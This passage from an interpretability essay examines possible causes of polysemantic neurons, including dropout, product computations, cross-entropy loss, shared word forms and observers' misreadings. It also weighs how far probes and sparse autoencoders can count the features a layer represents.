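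If redundancy uses up neurons, a network with dropout should represent fewer features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found this in small networks that had to decide whether the number of ones in a group of bits was odd or even. They trained a sparse autoencoder on each network's activations and calculated the share pᵢ of total activation that belonged to each learned feature. From these shares they computed an effective number of features,

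F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

which is 10 for ten equally active features and lower if some dominate. Dropout reduced F by up to 50%, most sharply in narrow networks. If dropout causes polysemanticity, it therefore does so while reducing superposition.

Bereska and colleagues call this result preliminary. Accuracy also fell as dropout increased, so F may have dropped partly because the networks learned less. F also describes a whole layer and doesn't show how many features each neuron carries.

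Dropout cannot be a general explanation, because developers don't usually train large language models with it. Dropout is meant to prevent overfitting, but Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025) explain in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* that these models hardly overfit, because they see their training data only once. In their experiments, models of up to 1.4 billion parameters performed better without dropout. The coding argument could still apply to other kinds of noise, but someone would have to show that a model is subject to enough of it.

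### Computations that need both inputs

Some computations are impossible if each neuron responds to only one feature, however many neurons there are. Suppose a network with one hidden layer and a linear output has to multiply two independent inputs, x and y. If every hidden neuron responds to only one input, the output has the form g(x) + h(y). For any function of this form, the outputs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have the same sum as the outputs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). For the product xy, these sums are 2 and −2, so the network cannot compute it.

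The network can instead use the identity

xy = ¼[(x + y)² − (x − y)²]

A network can compute the product xy from the squares of x + y and x − y, since xy is a quarter of the difference between them. Some neurons respond to x + y and others to x − y, and together they approximate the two squares. With four ReLU neurons, the network can compute |x + y| and |x − y|, using two neurons for each. Half the difference, (|x + y| − |x − y|)/2, has the same sign as xy and equals it whenever the larger of |x| and |y| is 1. It is less accurate elsewhere (for x = 2 and y = 1, it gives 1 instead of 2), but more neurons would allow a better approximation.

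Chan trained a four-neuron network on this task and found broadly the same type of solution across different random seeds and data distributions. Someone who varied one input at a time would see neurons that respond to both x and y, and might call them polysemantic. But there are four neurons for only two features, and in the four-neuron construction above, the directions for x and y are perpendicular, so that layer has no superposition.

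Chan notes that networks trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock) seem to multiply quantities partly in this way. Whittington and colleagues saw a related pattern in networks with five hidden ReLU layers. When the network had to compute a linear function of its inputs, all layers separated the features. When they cubed the inputs but kept the same targets, the early layers mixed features and only the later ones separated them. They suggest that early layers have to mix features to undo the cubing.

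A similar argument is the best-known explanation of mixed selectivity in the brain. Dorrell and colleagues attribute it to Rigotti and colleagues (2013). Suppose a later neuron must fire when exactly one of two features is present, but can only take a weighted sum of its inputs. It can't do this with just one clean neuron per feature. If the layer also has a neuron that fires when both features are present, the sum f₁ + f₂ − 2f₁f₂ gives the right answer. Mixed neurons therefore let a simple read-out compute functions that it couldn't compute from clean neurons alone. For this reason, Shi and colleagues say that any comparison with superposition should specify the target computation and the permitted read-out, as well as the statistics of the features.

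One could object that the neurons in the product example are not really mixed. If x + y and x − y are the natural features for multiplication, each neuron responds to just one of them and only looks polysemantic because the observer chose x and y as the features. Chan has some sympathy for this view, but he thinks the example explains only some seemingly polysemantic neurons and not the clearest cases in language models. A network multiplies two numbers because it needs their product, but there is no obvious reason for it to combine Korean text with HTTP requests.

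### Cross-entropy and ambiguous neurons

The loss function can also favor mixing features. Bricken and colleagues use this to explain why they failed to build language models with monosemantic neurons. They trained models with very sparse activations, in some cases allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues attribute the remaining polysemanticity to cross-entropy loss, which is −ln P when the model gives probability P to the correct next token.

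To see why, suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 tokens and two rare features, A and B, are equally common and never occur together. When either feature is present, it determines the next token. Otherwise, every token is equally likely. The model has a single neuron that is either on or off. Since A and B are rare, the model's best prediction when the neuron is off gives each token a probability of about 1/1,000.

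If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly, with a loss of 0. For B, the neuron is off and the loss is ln 1,000, or about 6.91. The average loss over inputs with A or B is 3.45. If the neuron fires for both, the model gives each of their two tokens a probability of ½, and the loss is always ln 2, or about 0.69. The ambiguous neuron is much better because it rules out 998 wrong tokens in both cases. It stays better until B is about 370 times rarer than A.

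The advantage disappears under squared error. If we compare the predicted probabilities with a target of 1 for the correct token and 0 for all others, the average error is 0.4995 for the clean neuron and 0.5 for the ambiguous one. If A is even slightly more common than B, the clean neuron is clearly better. As the probability given to the correct token approaches zero, cross-entropy grows without limit, while squared error stays bounded. Bricken and colleagues work through a smaller case with one neuron and four features, where a clean neuron has a loss of about 0.8 and a mixed one has a loss of about 0.7.

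Unlike the product example, this one involves a shortage of neurons. With a second neuron, A and B could each have their own, and the loss would fall to zero. In a wide layer that allows only one active neuron, the shortage is different, because the choice of that neuron has to encode everything about an input.

Whether this counts as superposition depends on the definition. Bricken and colleagues say it does not. It also does not count under the two-part definition of Prieto and colleagues, because the neuron's activation indicates that A or B is present but not which, so the best possible estimate of either feature has an R² of only about 0.5. But Elhage and colleagues also write that superposition "simply means that there are more features than dimensions". If a feature counts as represented whenever it affects the layer, this neuron represents two features in one dimension.

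It is also unclear how far the argument extends to ordinary language models. Many neurons are active at once in these models, so other neurons can indicate whether A or B is present. A neuron that fires more strongly for A than for B could also let later layers tell them apart, and the features might then be in superposition after all. Bricken and colleagues describe their experiments with a single active neuron only briefly and don't report how many neurons were mixed. The experiments are good evidence that removing superposition does not guarantee clean neurons, but they don't show how much of the mixing in an ordinary model comes from cross-entropy.

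## Neurons that look mixed because of how they are read

The explanations so far assume that polysemantic neurons really respond to unrelated features. But some neurons may look mixed only because an observer has misjudged what they respond to or whether those inputs are related.

### Words with several meanings

A language-model neuron may fire for both river banks and savings banks because it detects the word "bank", which makes it look polysemantic. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) tested how much of the overlap in neuron activity comes from shared words. They took 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different meanings, from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people have marked the meanings of words. They then compared four kinds of sentence pairs.

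| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "plant" as a factory in both sentences | "plant" as a factory and as a living thing |
| Different words | "plant" and "works", both as a factory | "plant" as a factory and an unrelated word |

For each sentence, they recorded the activations of a layer's neurons at the chosen word. Their main measure of overlap was the cosine similarity of the two activation vectors in a pair, which is the inner product divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. From the average similarities, M, they calculated a lexical contribution ratio:

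R_lex = (M_word − M_meaning) / (M_both − M_neither)

Here M_word is the average for pairs that share only the word, M_meaning for pairs that share only the meaning, M_both for pairs that share both, and M_neither for pairs that share neither.

In all nine models tested, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion parameters, a shared word produced more overlap than a shared meaning. In the largest, LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. In GPT-2, the ratio of shared-meaning to shared-word similarity fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last.

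The ratio is easier to interpret when converted into the word's share of the total effect, a calculation that is not in the paper. If a shared word adds a to the similarity, a shared meaning adds b, and the two effects are additive, then the ratio R_lex is (a − b)/(a + b) and the word's share is (1 + R_lex)/2. For GPT-2, this share is 87% in the first layer and 65% in the last, so even in the last layer a shared word adds almost twice as much to the similarity as a shared meaning.

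The comparison somewhat favors words, because two sentences can contain the same word, while synonyms rarely have exactly the same meaning. Also, only 251 of the 407 words had suitable synonyms.

Some of the overlap probably comes from the input. Ait Hou and Hwa also found ratios of 0.71 to 0.89 in the word embeddings, before any computation by the model. In six of the eight models, the ratio was higher in the first layer than in the embeddings, which they interpret as the model amplifying the effect. But in BERT and ELECTRA, which process text in both directions, it was lower in the first layer, and in GPT-2 it was lower by the second. A simpler interpretation is that information about the word is strong at the input and fades as the model computes the meaning.

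### How many polysemantic neurons are word detectors

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to split mixed neurons into cleaner units, usually called features. Ait Hou and Hwa tested words with two meanings and found that 18% to 36% of the autoencoder features active for those words fired about equally for both meanings. An autoencoder with four times as many features did no better at separating the meanings.

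Some of these features may not be word detectors. One fires about equally for both meanings of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. That is too often for it to identify any particular word, although Ait Hou and Hwa say that it encodes word form.

For neurons that a standard score flags as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activate them share a word form. This figure applies only to inputs built around words with several meanings, so it doesn't measure what share of all polysemanticity is due to shared words.

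To correct the score, Ait Hou and Hwa find word detectors, the 50 neurons in a layer that respond most consistently and specifically to a given word. They then lower the detectors' scores by an amount that depends on the layer's R_lex. In GPT-2, this correction reclassifies 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6 and 10.4% on average across layers.

These percentages don't conflict with the 57%, because they are shares of neurons and the 57% is a share of pairs of inputs. Suppose a neuron fires for five sentences about savings banks, five about river banks and two about dancing. These sentences form 45 pairs with different meanings, and 25 of those pairs, or 56%, share the word "bank". The neuron still responds to both "bank" and "dance", so it remains polysemantic.

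The correction also covers only the 50 strongest detectors for each word, so Ait Hou and Hwa call their result a conservative lower bound. But the correction can also reclassify too many neurons. It lowers every detector's score in a layer by the same amount, so it could reclassify a neuron that detects "bank" and responds to something unrelated.

The study can't explain neurons that respond to different words, such as the one that fires for both Korean text and HTTP requests, or polysemantic neurons in image classifiers, which don't process words. It also doesn't rule out superposition among the word detectors themselves, since word forms are features too. Ait Hou and Hwa accept that superposition exists and argue only that researchers should separate out the effect of shared words before attributing the remaining overlap to superposition.

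### Concepts the observer lacks

A neuron can also look mixed because the observer has no name for the one concept it tracks. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) describes a hypothetical neuron that fires only for pets. In a set of six animal pictures, it fires for two dogs and a cat but not for the other three. We can score a description by its precision (the share of pictures matching it that activate the neuron) and its recall (the share of activating pictures that match it).

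| Description | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 |

A neuron that responds to pets can seem to have two meanings to an observer who measures only precision, because "dog" and "cat" both have perfect precision. Measuring recall shows that each description is incomplete, but the observer still needs the concept "pet" to find the single description that fits.

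A reader's comment on Chan's post gives an example with a less familiar concept. A model monitors a physical system, and one direction in its activations tracks entropy, roughly the number of microscopic arrangements that fit the system's overall state. A researcher who knows little thermodynamics notices that the activation rises when the system gets warmer and when two separate gases mix. The researcher sees no connection between the two and concludes that the direction is polysemantic.

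Chan replied that he had grouped such cases with neurons that mix inputs because a computation requires the mixing. He did so because people derive entropy from observations. However, he agreed that the more central point was that the observer does not understand the concept.

Knowing the right concept would allow a precise test, as this example (not from the comment) shows. Suppose one mole of helium and one mole of argon are in separate containers of equal size at 300 kelvin. Letting the gases mix raises their total entropy by 2R ln 2, where R is the gas constant. Keeping them apart and heating both to 476 kelvin at constant volume raises it by the same amount. If the direction tracks entropy, its activation should rise equally in both cases, whereas an arbitrary mixture of "warm" and "mixed" would do so only by coincidence.

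This explanation is almost impossible to rule out without a candidate concept, because any set of inputs might share a property that nobody has thought of. It becomes testable once someone proposes a concept that predicts how the neuron will respond to new inputs.

### Judging a neuron by its strongest responses

People often describe a neuron from only the few inputs that activate it most. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed that this can be misleading. They collected about 625,000 sentences from four sources and recorded the 768 numbers that BERT's final layer produces as a summary of each sentence. They treated each position as a neuron and looked for patterns in the ten sentences that activated it most.

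Neuron 221 seemed to have a clear meaning that depended on the source of the text. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that activated it most asked about the meanings of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Across the four sources, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

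The researchers also looked at random directions, each a random weighted combination of all 768 positions, and at random sets of ten sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

| What the ten sentences were | Sets judged | Sets in which both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
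| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Shi and colleagues point out that the paper gives no confidence intervals. With samples this small, the true rates for neurons and random directions could differ by a lot, but chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between either and random sentences.

Random directions produce patterns because BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close to each other and have something in common, even if the direction has no general meaning. The four sources also occupy different regions of BERT's space, so each supplies a different group of similar sentences. Some patterns may come from the people judging the sentences, some of whom found patterns much more readily than others.

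Top examples can therefore mislead an observer into thinking that neuron 221 has a single clear meaning, if they come from one source, or three unrelated meanings, if they are combined from three sources. The neuron may represent none of these meanings.

Neurons and random directions tied in BERT's final output, which has no element-wise activation function and so, like a word embedding, no obvious privileged basis. The tie is therefore weaker evidence about neurons in a hidden layer with a ReLU. Bolukbasi and colleagues examined earlier layers only informally.

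Even with a single source, a neuron's strongest responses show only part of its behavior. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) criticizes earlier studies that showed people only the strongest inputs and asked whether a description matched them. That test measures only recall, so it couldn't distinguish "pet" from "animal" in the earlier example.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found that this kind of error is common. They tested 300 of GPT-4's highest-scoring explanations of neurons in GPT-2 XL on sentences chosen to reveal mistakes. The average precision was 0.64. The average recall was 0.50, meaning that about half of the words and phrases that activated a neuron did not fit its explanation. For example, a neuron that GPT-4 had linked to days of the week also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of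 Independence.

The original scores missed such errors because they used only ten text samples per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. In these cases, relying on top examples made neurons look more selective than they were. But Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as a response, so some of the extra responses they found may be very weak. If weak responses were ignored, fewer neurons would count as polysemantic.

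The criterion for calling a neuron polysemantic can also make neurons look more mixed. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) calls a neuron polysemantic if it is among the 30% with the highest activations for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, the lists of top neurons for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60%. Two unrelated lists would overlap by 30%, but a neuron with high activations for all text would appear on both lists without representing either class.

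Haider and colleagues found that different classes often activate the same neuron in different ranges, which they interpret as several concepts sharing the neuron. But for opposite classes, like positive and negative reviews, the neuron could represent a single quantity, such as how favorable the review is.

### Mixed responses that remain

Better descriptions can explain some puzzling neurons. Olah and colleagues write that many neurons in image classifiers seem mysterious at first but turn out to do something simple. Others, such as one that responds to both cats and cars, still seem to combine unrelated things.

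The researchers also checked that neuron with computed images, so the evidence doesn't depend on a few top examples from one dataset. The neuron could still be responding to an unfamiliar concept that cats and cars share, but that concept would have to predict its responses to other inputs. If the neuron tracked sleek outlines, for example, it should also respond to sleek things that are neither cats nor cars. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* concludes that, as far as anyone can tell, the neuron does not respond to a feature shared by cats and cars.

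A neuron can still look mixed when researchers examine its weaker activations as well as its strongest. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) divides a neuron's activations into ranges and describes each range separately. One neuron in an image model responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

After the correction by Ait Hou and Hwa, about nine in ten flagged GPT-2 neurons are still classified as polysemantic. The correction tests only for shared words, so some of these neurons may still track a concept the observer doesn't have.

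## Whether trained models hold more features than dimensions

Superposition requires a layer to have more features than dimensions, while most other causes of genuinely mixed neurons do not. Counting the features in a trained layer should therefore help distinguish superposition from those causes, but researchers disagree about how to do this.

### What a count would have to show

To show that features share neurons for lack of room, one would have to show that their directions overlap and that a decoder can recover more than m features from m neurons. Shi and colleagues combine these requirements in the packing degree, the size of the largest set of features in superposition divided by m. The packing degree can't exceed 1 if the directions are perpendicular. In the earlier example of two rare features on one neuron, it is 2 if the decoder may treat positive and negative activations differently,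 and 0 if the decoder must be linear and the tolerance is below 0.5.

Recovering more properties than a model has dimensions does not show that it holds more features than dimensions if some of those properties have no direction of their own. Suppose two neurons carry one feature each, A and B, and each feature is independently present half the time. A nonlinear decoder can work out from the two activations whether exactly one feature is present. This property is uncorrelated with A and with B, so the decoder recovers three uncorrelated properties from two neurons. But the third property has no direction of its own because the decoder computed it, and both neurons are monosemantic.

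A list of neuron labels isn't enough to determine whether a layer's feature directions overlap or how many features the layer represents. Suppose two neurons both have the labels "Korean text" and "car fronts". The directions for these two features could be (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), which are perpendicular, or (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), which have an inner product of 0.96. Similarly, if 512 neurons have five labels each, the list has 2,560 entries, but the layer may represent only 512 features that each affect five neurons.

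Overlap is also hard to measure directly, because it can be tiny for any one pair. Shi and colleagues review a classical result that if n directions of length 1 share m dimensions, the largest inner product has a size of at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For a million features in 10,000 dimensions, this is only 0.01, so a small error in the estimated directions could create or hide an overlap of that size. But the overlaps are large in total. A related bound implies that a feature's squared inner products with all the others sum to at least 99 on average, compared with 1 for its squared length.

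### Probes for named features

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a named property from a layer's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019 that tested whether activations contained information such as syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. These studies produced a long list of properties, but each probe can detect only a property that researchers chose in advance. To count more features than a language model's layer has dimensions, researchers using probes would need labelled examples of thousands of properties.

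Linear probes also have a mathematical limit (this calculation is not in either survey). If the features are uncorrelated, the R² scores of the best linear probes can add up to at most m, because m activations can vary in at most m independent ways. The two features on one neuron reach this limit exactly, with a score of 0.5 each. At most about 1.1m features can therefore score 0.9 or higher, and if a layer held ten times as many uncorrelated features as dimensions, their average score would be at most 0.1. We should therefore expect low linear scores under heavy superposition, and Shi and colleagues warn against reading a low score as a sign that a feature is absent.

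Nonlinear probes can exceed the limit, but they can also compute properties that the layer doesn't represent separately, like "exactly one of A and B". Whether probes find more than m features therefore depends on how much computation we let them do. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the property. Barez and colleagues stress that researchers must consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network.

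### Sparse autoencoders and the effective number of features

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without listing properties in advance. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned directions. Researchers call each unit of the autoencoder a latent and the set of learned directions a dictionary. If every latent matched one feature of the network, the number of features would equal the number of latents that ever fire.

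A count of latents is difficult to interpret because the researcher chooses how many there are. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on layers of Gemma-2-2B, an open language model with 2,304 dimensions per layer. Only 0.1% of the latents were practically never active, so counting the others gives about 32 features per dimension, the ratio they had chosen. The count hardly changed when they fixed all the latents' directions at random values and trained only the other parameters, which left 0.5% of the latents inactive.

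Bereska and colleagues try to make the count less arbitrary with their effective number of features, F, which gives less weight to latents with a small share of the total activation. They divide F by the number of neurons and treat a ratio above 1 as superposition. To validate the method, they trained 100 toy models, at different levels of sparsity, to compress 20 features into five neurons. The values from sparse autoencoders had a correlation of 0.94 with values computed directly from the toy models' weights.

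The ratio is not always above 1. Bereska and colleagues measured small transformers that reverse or sort a sequence, and found about 12 effective features for reversing and 10 for sorting. When they compressed the networks to fewer dimensions than these counts, the number of effective features fell along with the width, and performance eventually collapsed. They suggest that these tasks use the same features on nearly every input, so the features are not sparse enough to share dimensions.

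F also changes during training. In a network learning addition modulo 53, F dropped sharply when the network stopped memorizing examples and began to answer new ones correctly. Adversarial training, which uses inputs altered to fool the network, had mixed effects. It increased F by up to 100% when the network sorted images into two classes and reduced F by up to 60% when there were ten.

In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents were active. The method counted 5,600 effective features there according to the paper's text, but 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons, according to a figure caption. Even the lower count would be about 11 times the number of neurons.

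Bereska and colleagues recommend F for comparing networks measured in the same way, such as networks with and without dropout, but not as a literal count of features. One reason is that F gives little weight to rare features, which are the most likely to share dimensions. Suppose ten common features account for 90% of a layer's activation and 90 rare ones for the remaining 10%, divided equally within each group. F is then about 17, although the layer represents 100 features.

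### Does the count grow with the dictionary?

A larger dictionary can split one feature into several latents. If a layer has two perpendicular features and the autoencoder uses three equally active latents for each, F is 6 and the ratio is 3, although the layer has no superposition. Bereska and colleagues compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases when the ruler is shorter.

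They found that the count can level off. They trained networks with 64 neurons on a simple task with few meaningful features and tried dictionaries from half to 16 times the layer's width. With an L1 penalty of at least 0.1, F stopped growing. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept growing over the whole range of dictionary sizes, and with a penalty of 10, the autoencoder suppressed the features altogether.

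This is a good argument that a count needn't depend entirely on dictionary size, but researchers still have to choose the penalty. They knew roughly how many features to expect in this task, but they don't for a language model, where a count that levels off could also mean that the penalty has suppressed rare features. Bereska and colleagues propose counting only features that separate from one another across several dictionary sizes, since latents that always fire together are probably parts of one feature. They tried to find such groups from eigenvalues, but the covariance matrix of m activations has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, a limit that also restricts linear probes.

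### Interpretable latents in untrained networks

A more basic worry is that sparse autoencoders also seem to work on networks that have learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders on trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of each model with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent based on text that activated it. It then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other text activated the latent.

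In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. In many settings, the autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of both versions about equally well. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each word or word fragment a new random vector every time it appeared.

Heap and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The input may already be in superposition, and random layers may preserve it, since multiplying a sum of feature directions by a random matrix gives a sum of new directions. Random layers may also create the appearance of superposition. When the researchers passed Gaussian noise, which has no underlying sparse features, through a small random network, autoencoders could reconstruct the output almost as sparsely as the output for data that did have such features.

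The autoencoders trained on random transformers may have found features that were really there. A language model's vocabulary has many more tokens than a layer has dimensions, and each token has its own vector even in a random network. Since only one token occupies each position, a decoder can probably identify it. Token identities can then be in superposition without any training. Heap and colleagues accept that autoencoders may be interpreting a random network correctly. In that case, a high feature count is correct but isn't evidence about features the model has learned.

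Defenders of sparse autoencoders can also point to differences between trained and random networks that the overall scores miss. In the random networks, most latents responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. The gap in description scores was also wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every autoencoder result with one from a random network, though they don't claim that autoencoders fail to find learned features. A count of learned features needs the same comparison.

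### Directions that stay close to random

The count is also unreliable if the latents' directions aren't the ones the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, where an average of 20 features were present at a time. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and the correct target for how many latents should be active. The table shows how many true features had a close match among the latents.

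| Type of autoencoder | All features equally common | Some features much rarer than others |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7% to 9% |

When features had unequal frequencies, which is more realistic, all four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance in the data but mainly found the most common features. An autoencoder can therefore have the right number of latents and reconstruct activations fairly well while most of its directions are wrong.

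For real language models, whose true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose directions had to stay close to their random starts, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 throughout training. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones. They explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the fully trained ones, and their description score was 0.87, compared with 0.90. In a test that edits a single fact, such as the country a city is in, while leaving others unchanged, they scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72.

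A cosine similarity of 0.8 to the random start still allows a lot of learning. A direction of length 1 can be 0.8 times its random start plus 0.6 times any perpendicular direction (this calculation is not in the paper). It can therefore have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature that was perpendicular to the start, whereas two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the autoencoders explained only 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing, so learning the directions makes a difference. But the frozen autoencoders could match fully trained ones at detecting a concept, such as the sentiment of a text, from a single latent.

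Korznikov and colleagues say their findings count against the usual scores, not against sparse autoencoders in general. TopK autoencoders succeeded on equally common features, which supports that distinction. The criticism is still serious for attempts to count features, because researchers rely on these scores to argue that latents match features.

### Latents that merge or miss features

Sparse autoencoders can also count too few features. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* works out when an autoencoder should merge two features even though their directions are perpendicular. In the simplest case, there are three features, i, j and k, but only two latents, and both latents may be active at once. The autoencoder can devote one latent to j and one to k, or replace the latent for j with one that stands for i and j together. The joint latent gives a lower reconstruction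 error if

P(j with i) > P(j without i)

so merging is better when more than half of the inputs that contain j also contain i. For independent features, this means that i must be present in more than half of all inputs.

Merging can also lead someone who treats latents as features to conclude that a layer's feature directions overlap when they don't. In some cases, the best autoencoder has one latent for features i and j together and another for j alone. The two latents' directions have an inner product of 0.71, although the features' directions are perpendicular.

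The calculation assumes fewer latents than features, and the paper presents it as a principle rather than a description of real autoencoders. Unrelated rare features seldom meet the condition, so this kind of merging is unlikely to explain a latent for both Korean text and HTTP requests. A larger dictionary with more active latents would reduce the pressure to merge but make splitting more likely, so enlarging the dictionary isn't enough to correct a feature count.

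Even an autoencoder with the right directions can miss features. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features along directions 120 degrees apart, as in the earlier colour example. If their values are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, a simple autoencoder that uses exactly these directions returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Values of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activations as the true values, so no decoder could be certain which set is right. However, the autoencoder's answer does not reproduce those activations.

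Cui and colleagues prove that such an autoencoder exactly recovers the features when they are extremely sparse, which in effect means at most one is present at a time. Features in language are rare individually, but many can be present at once. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, allowed between 80 and 320 active latents per token on average. The proof therefore gives little assurance about feature counts in language models.

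### From a layer to a single neuron

If somebody solved these problems and showed that a trained layer has many more features than dimensions, some of its neurons would have to be mixed, but a particular neuron could still be mixed for another reason. For example, suppose a layer of three neurons represents four features. Features A and B lie along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2, while C and D lie along (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1). If C and D rarely occur together, a suitable decoder can recover all four.

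The feature count is correctly above the number of neurons, and all three neurons are mixed. But fitting four features into three neurons requires only one mixed neuron. Neuron 3 is mixed because C and D share its dimension, while neurons 1 and 2 are mixed because A and B are rotated away from the axes. Giving A and B a neuron each would leave only neuron 3 mixed, without changing the count.

Many feature counts don't concern neurons with a privileged basis. Heap and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues, for example, both studied the residual stream. A high count there would support superposition in the model, but it couldn't explain why a neuron in a ReLU layer responds to both citations and Korean text. Explaining that would require knowing the directions of the features that drive the neuron, and whether the layer had enough dimensions to separate them.

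## What happens to mixed neurons when width, seed or training changes

A feature count describes a whole layer. To find out why a single neuron is mixed, researchers can change the network and see whether the neuron stays mixed. The table gives each explanation's predictions for five such changes, assuming the task's features stay the same. These predictions are deductions from the theories, and only some have been tested in toy models.

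| Explanation | More neurons | New random seed | New learning rate | No penalty or noise | Splitting a mixed neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too few neurons | Mixing can end once m reaches n | Similar amount, partners may change | Little change | Little change, or more mixing | Loss falls if the split adds a neuron, rises if it displaces a feature |
| Chance collisions | Number of mixed neurons falls as 1/m | Similar amount, new partners | Little change | Features stop concentrating on single neurons | Parts can separate at the same loss |
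| Training stops at a mixed solution | Mixing can persist | Amount and partners may change | Large change | Depends on the task | Parts can separate at the same or lower loss |
| Mixing pays | Mixing persists | Same partners, if the data make them pay | Little change | Mixing ends if the penalty or noise made it pay | Parts mix again, or loss rises |
| The observer misreads the neuron | Apparent mixing persists | Same apparent partners | Little change | Little change | Both parts fire for the same inputs |

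### More neurons

Suppose a task involves 1,000 features. If neurons are mixed only because there are more features than neurons, a layer with at least 1,000 neurons should have no mixed ones. If chance collisions cause the mixing, the number of mixed neurons should follow the earlier estimate of n²/4m.

| Neurons | Mixed neurons if room is the only cause | Mixed neurons from chance collisions | Chance collisions as a share of neurons in use |
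|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 250 | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 25 | 2.6% |
| 250,000 | 0 | 1 | 0.1% |

The last column leaves out idle neurons, which can mislead researchers who examine only a sample. At a width of 10,000, a random sample of 300 neurons has a 47% chance of containing no mixed neuron, so a researcher could wrongly conclude that the extra width had removed the mixing. A sample of 300 neurons in use should contain about eight mixed ones.

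Extra width is a weak test of both the capacity and chance-collision explanations if wider networks also learn more features. For example, if the number of features always equals the number of neurons, chance collisions leave a quarter of all neurons mixed at every width.

Neurons don't seem to become less mixed as language models grow, and researchers have reported that monosemantic neurons become scarcer. But larger models probably also represent more features, so isolating the effect of width requires keeping the number of features fixed. Jermyn and colleagues did this and found that ordinary training still left many mixed neurons when there were more neurons than features.

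Overlap that comes from shared words hardly depends on width. Ait Hou and Hwa compared models with 3,072 to 28,672 neurons per layer. If we convert their ratios as before, the word accounts for about 65% of the combined effect of word and meaning in GPT-2, 64% in Pythia-12B and 63% in LLaMA-2-13B, in the layer where the word matters least. The share is nearly the same in GPT-2 and Pythia-12B even though Pythia-12B has nearly seven times as many neurons per layer. These models also differ in depth and training text, but the result is what we would expect if the neurons detect words.

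### The same partners in every run?

A random seed sets a network's initial weights and usually the order of its training examples. With a new seed, chance collisions between features should produce about as many mixed neurons, but with different combinations of features than before.

In the toy network with 256 features and 256 neurons, about 64 of the 32,640 possible pairs of features share a neuron. If the pairs form by chance, two runs should have about 64 × 64/32,640 = 0.13 pairs in common. (This calculation is not in the post by Lecomte and colleagues.) Even three or four recurring pairs would be strong evidence that something other than chance was involved.

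In a trained model, researchers first have to match features across runs, and their tools also add variation. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) ran several tools three times each on the same data from one vision model. Even the most stable type of sparse autoencoder found directions that were only 87% similar between runs on average. A seed test should therefore begin by rerunning the tool on one network to measure how many pairs change when the network stays the same.

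Some pairs of interfering features seem to recur across models. *Signal in the Noise* reports that Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, two small language models, share patterns of interference between features with unrelated meanings. Random initial weights would rarely produce the same pairs in two separate models, although the odds depend on how many pairs count as interfering. The features came from sparse autoencoders, so the finding doesn't show that the same features share single neurons.

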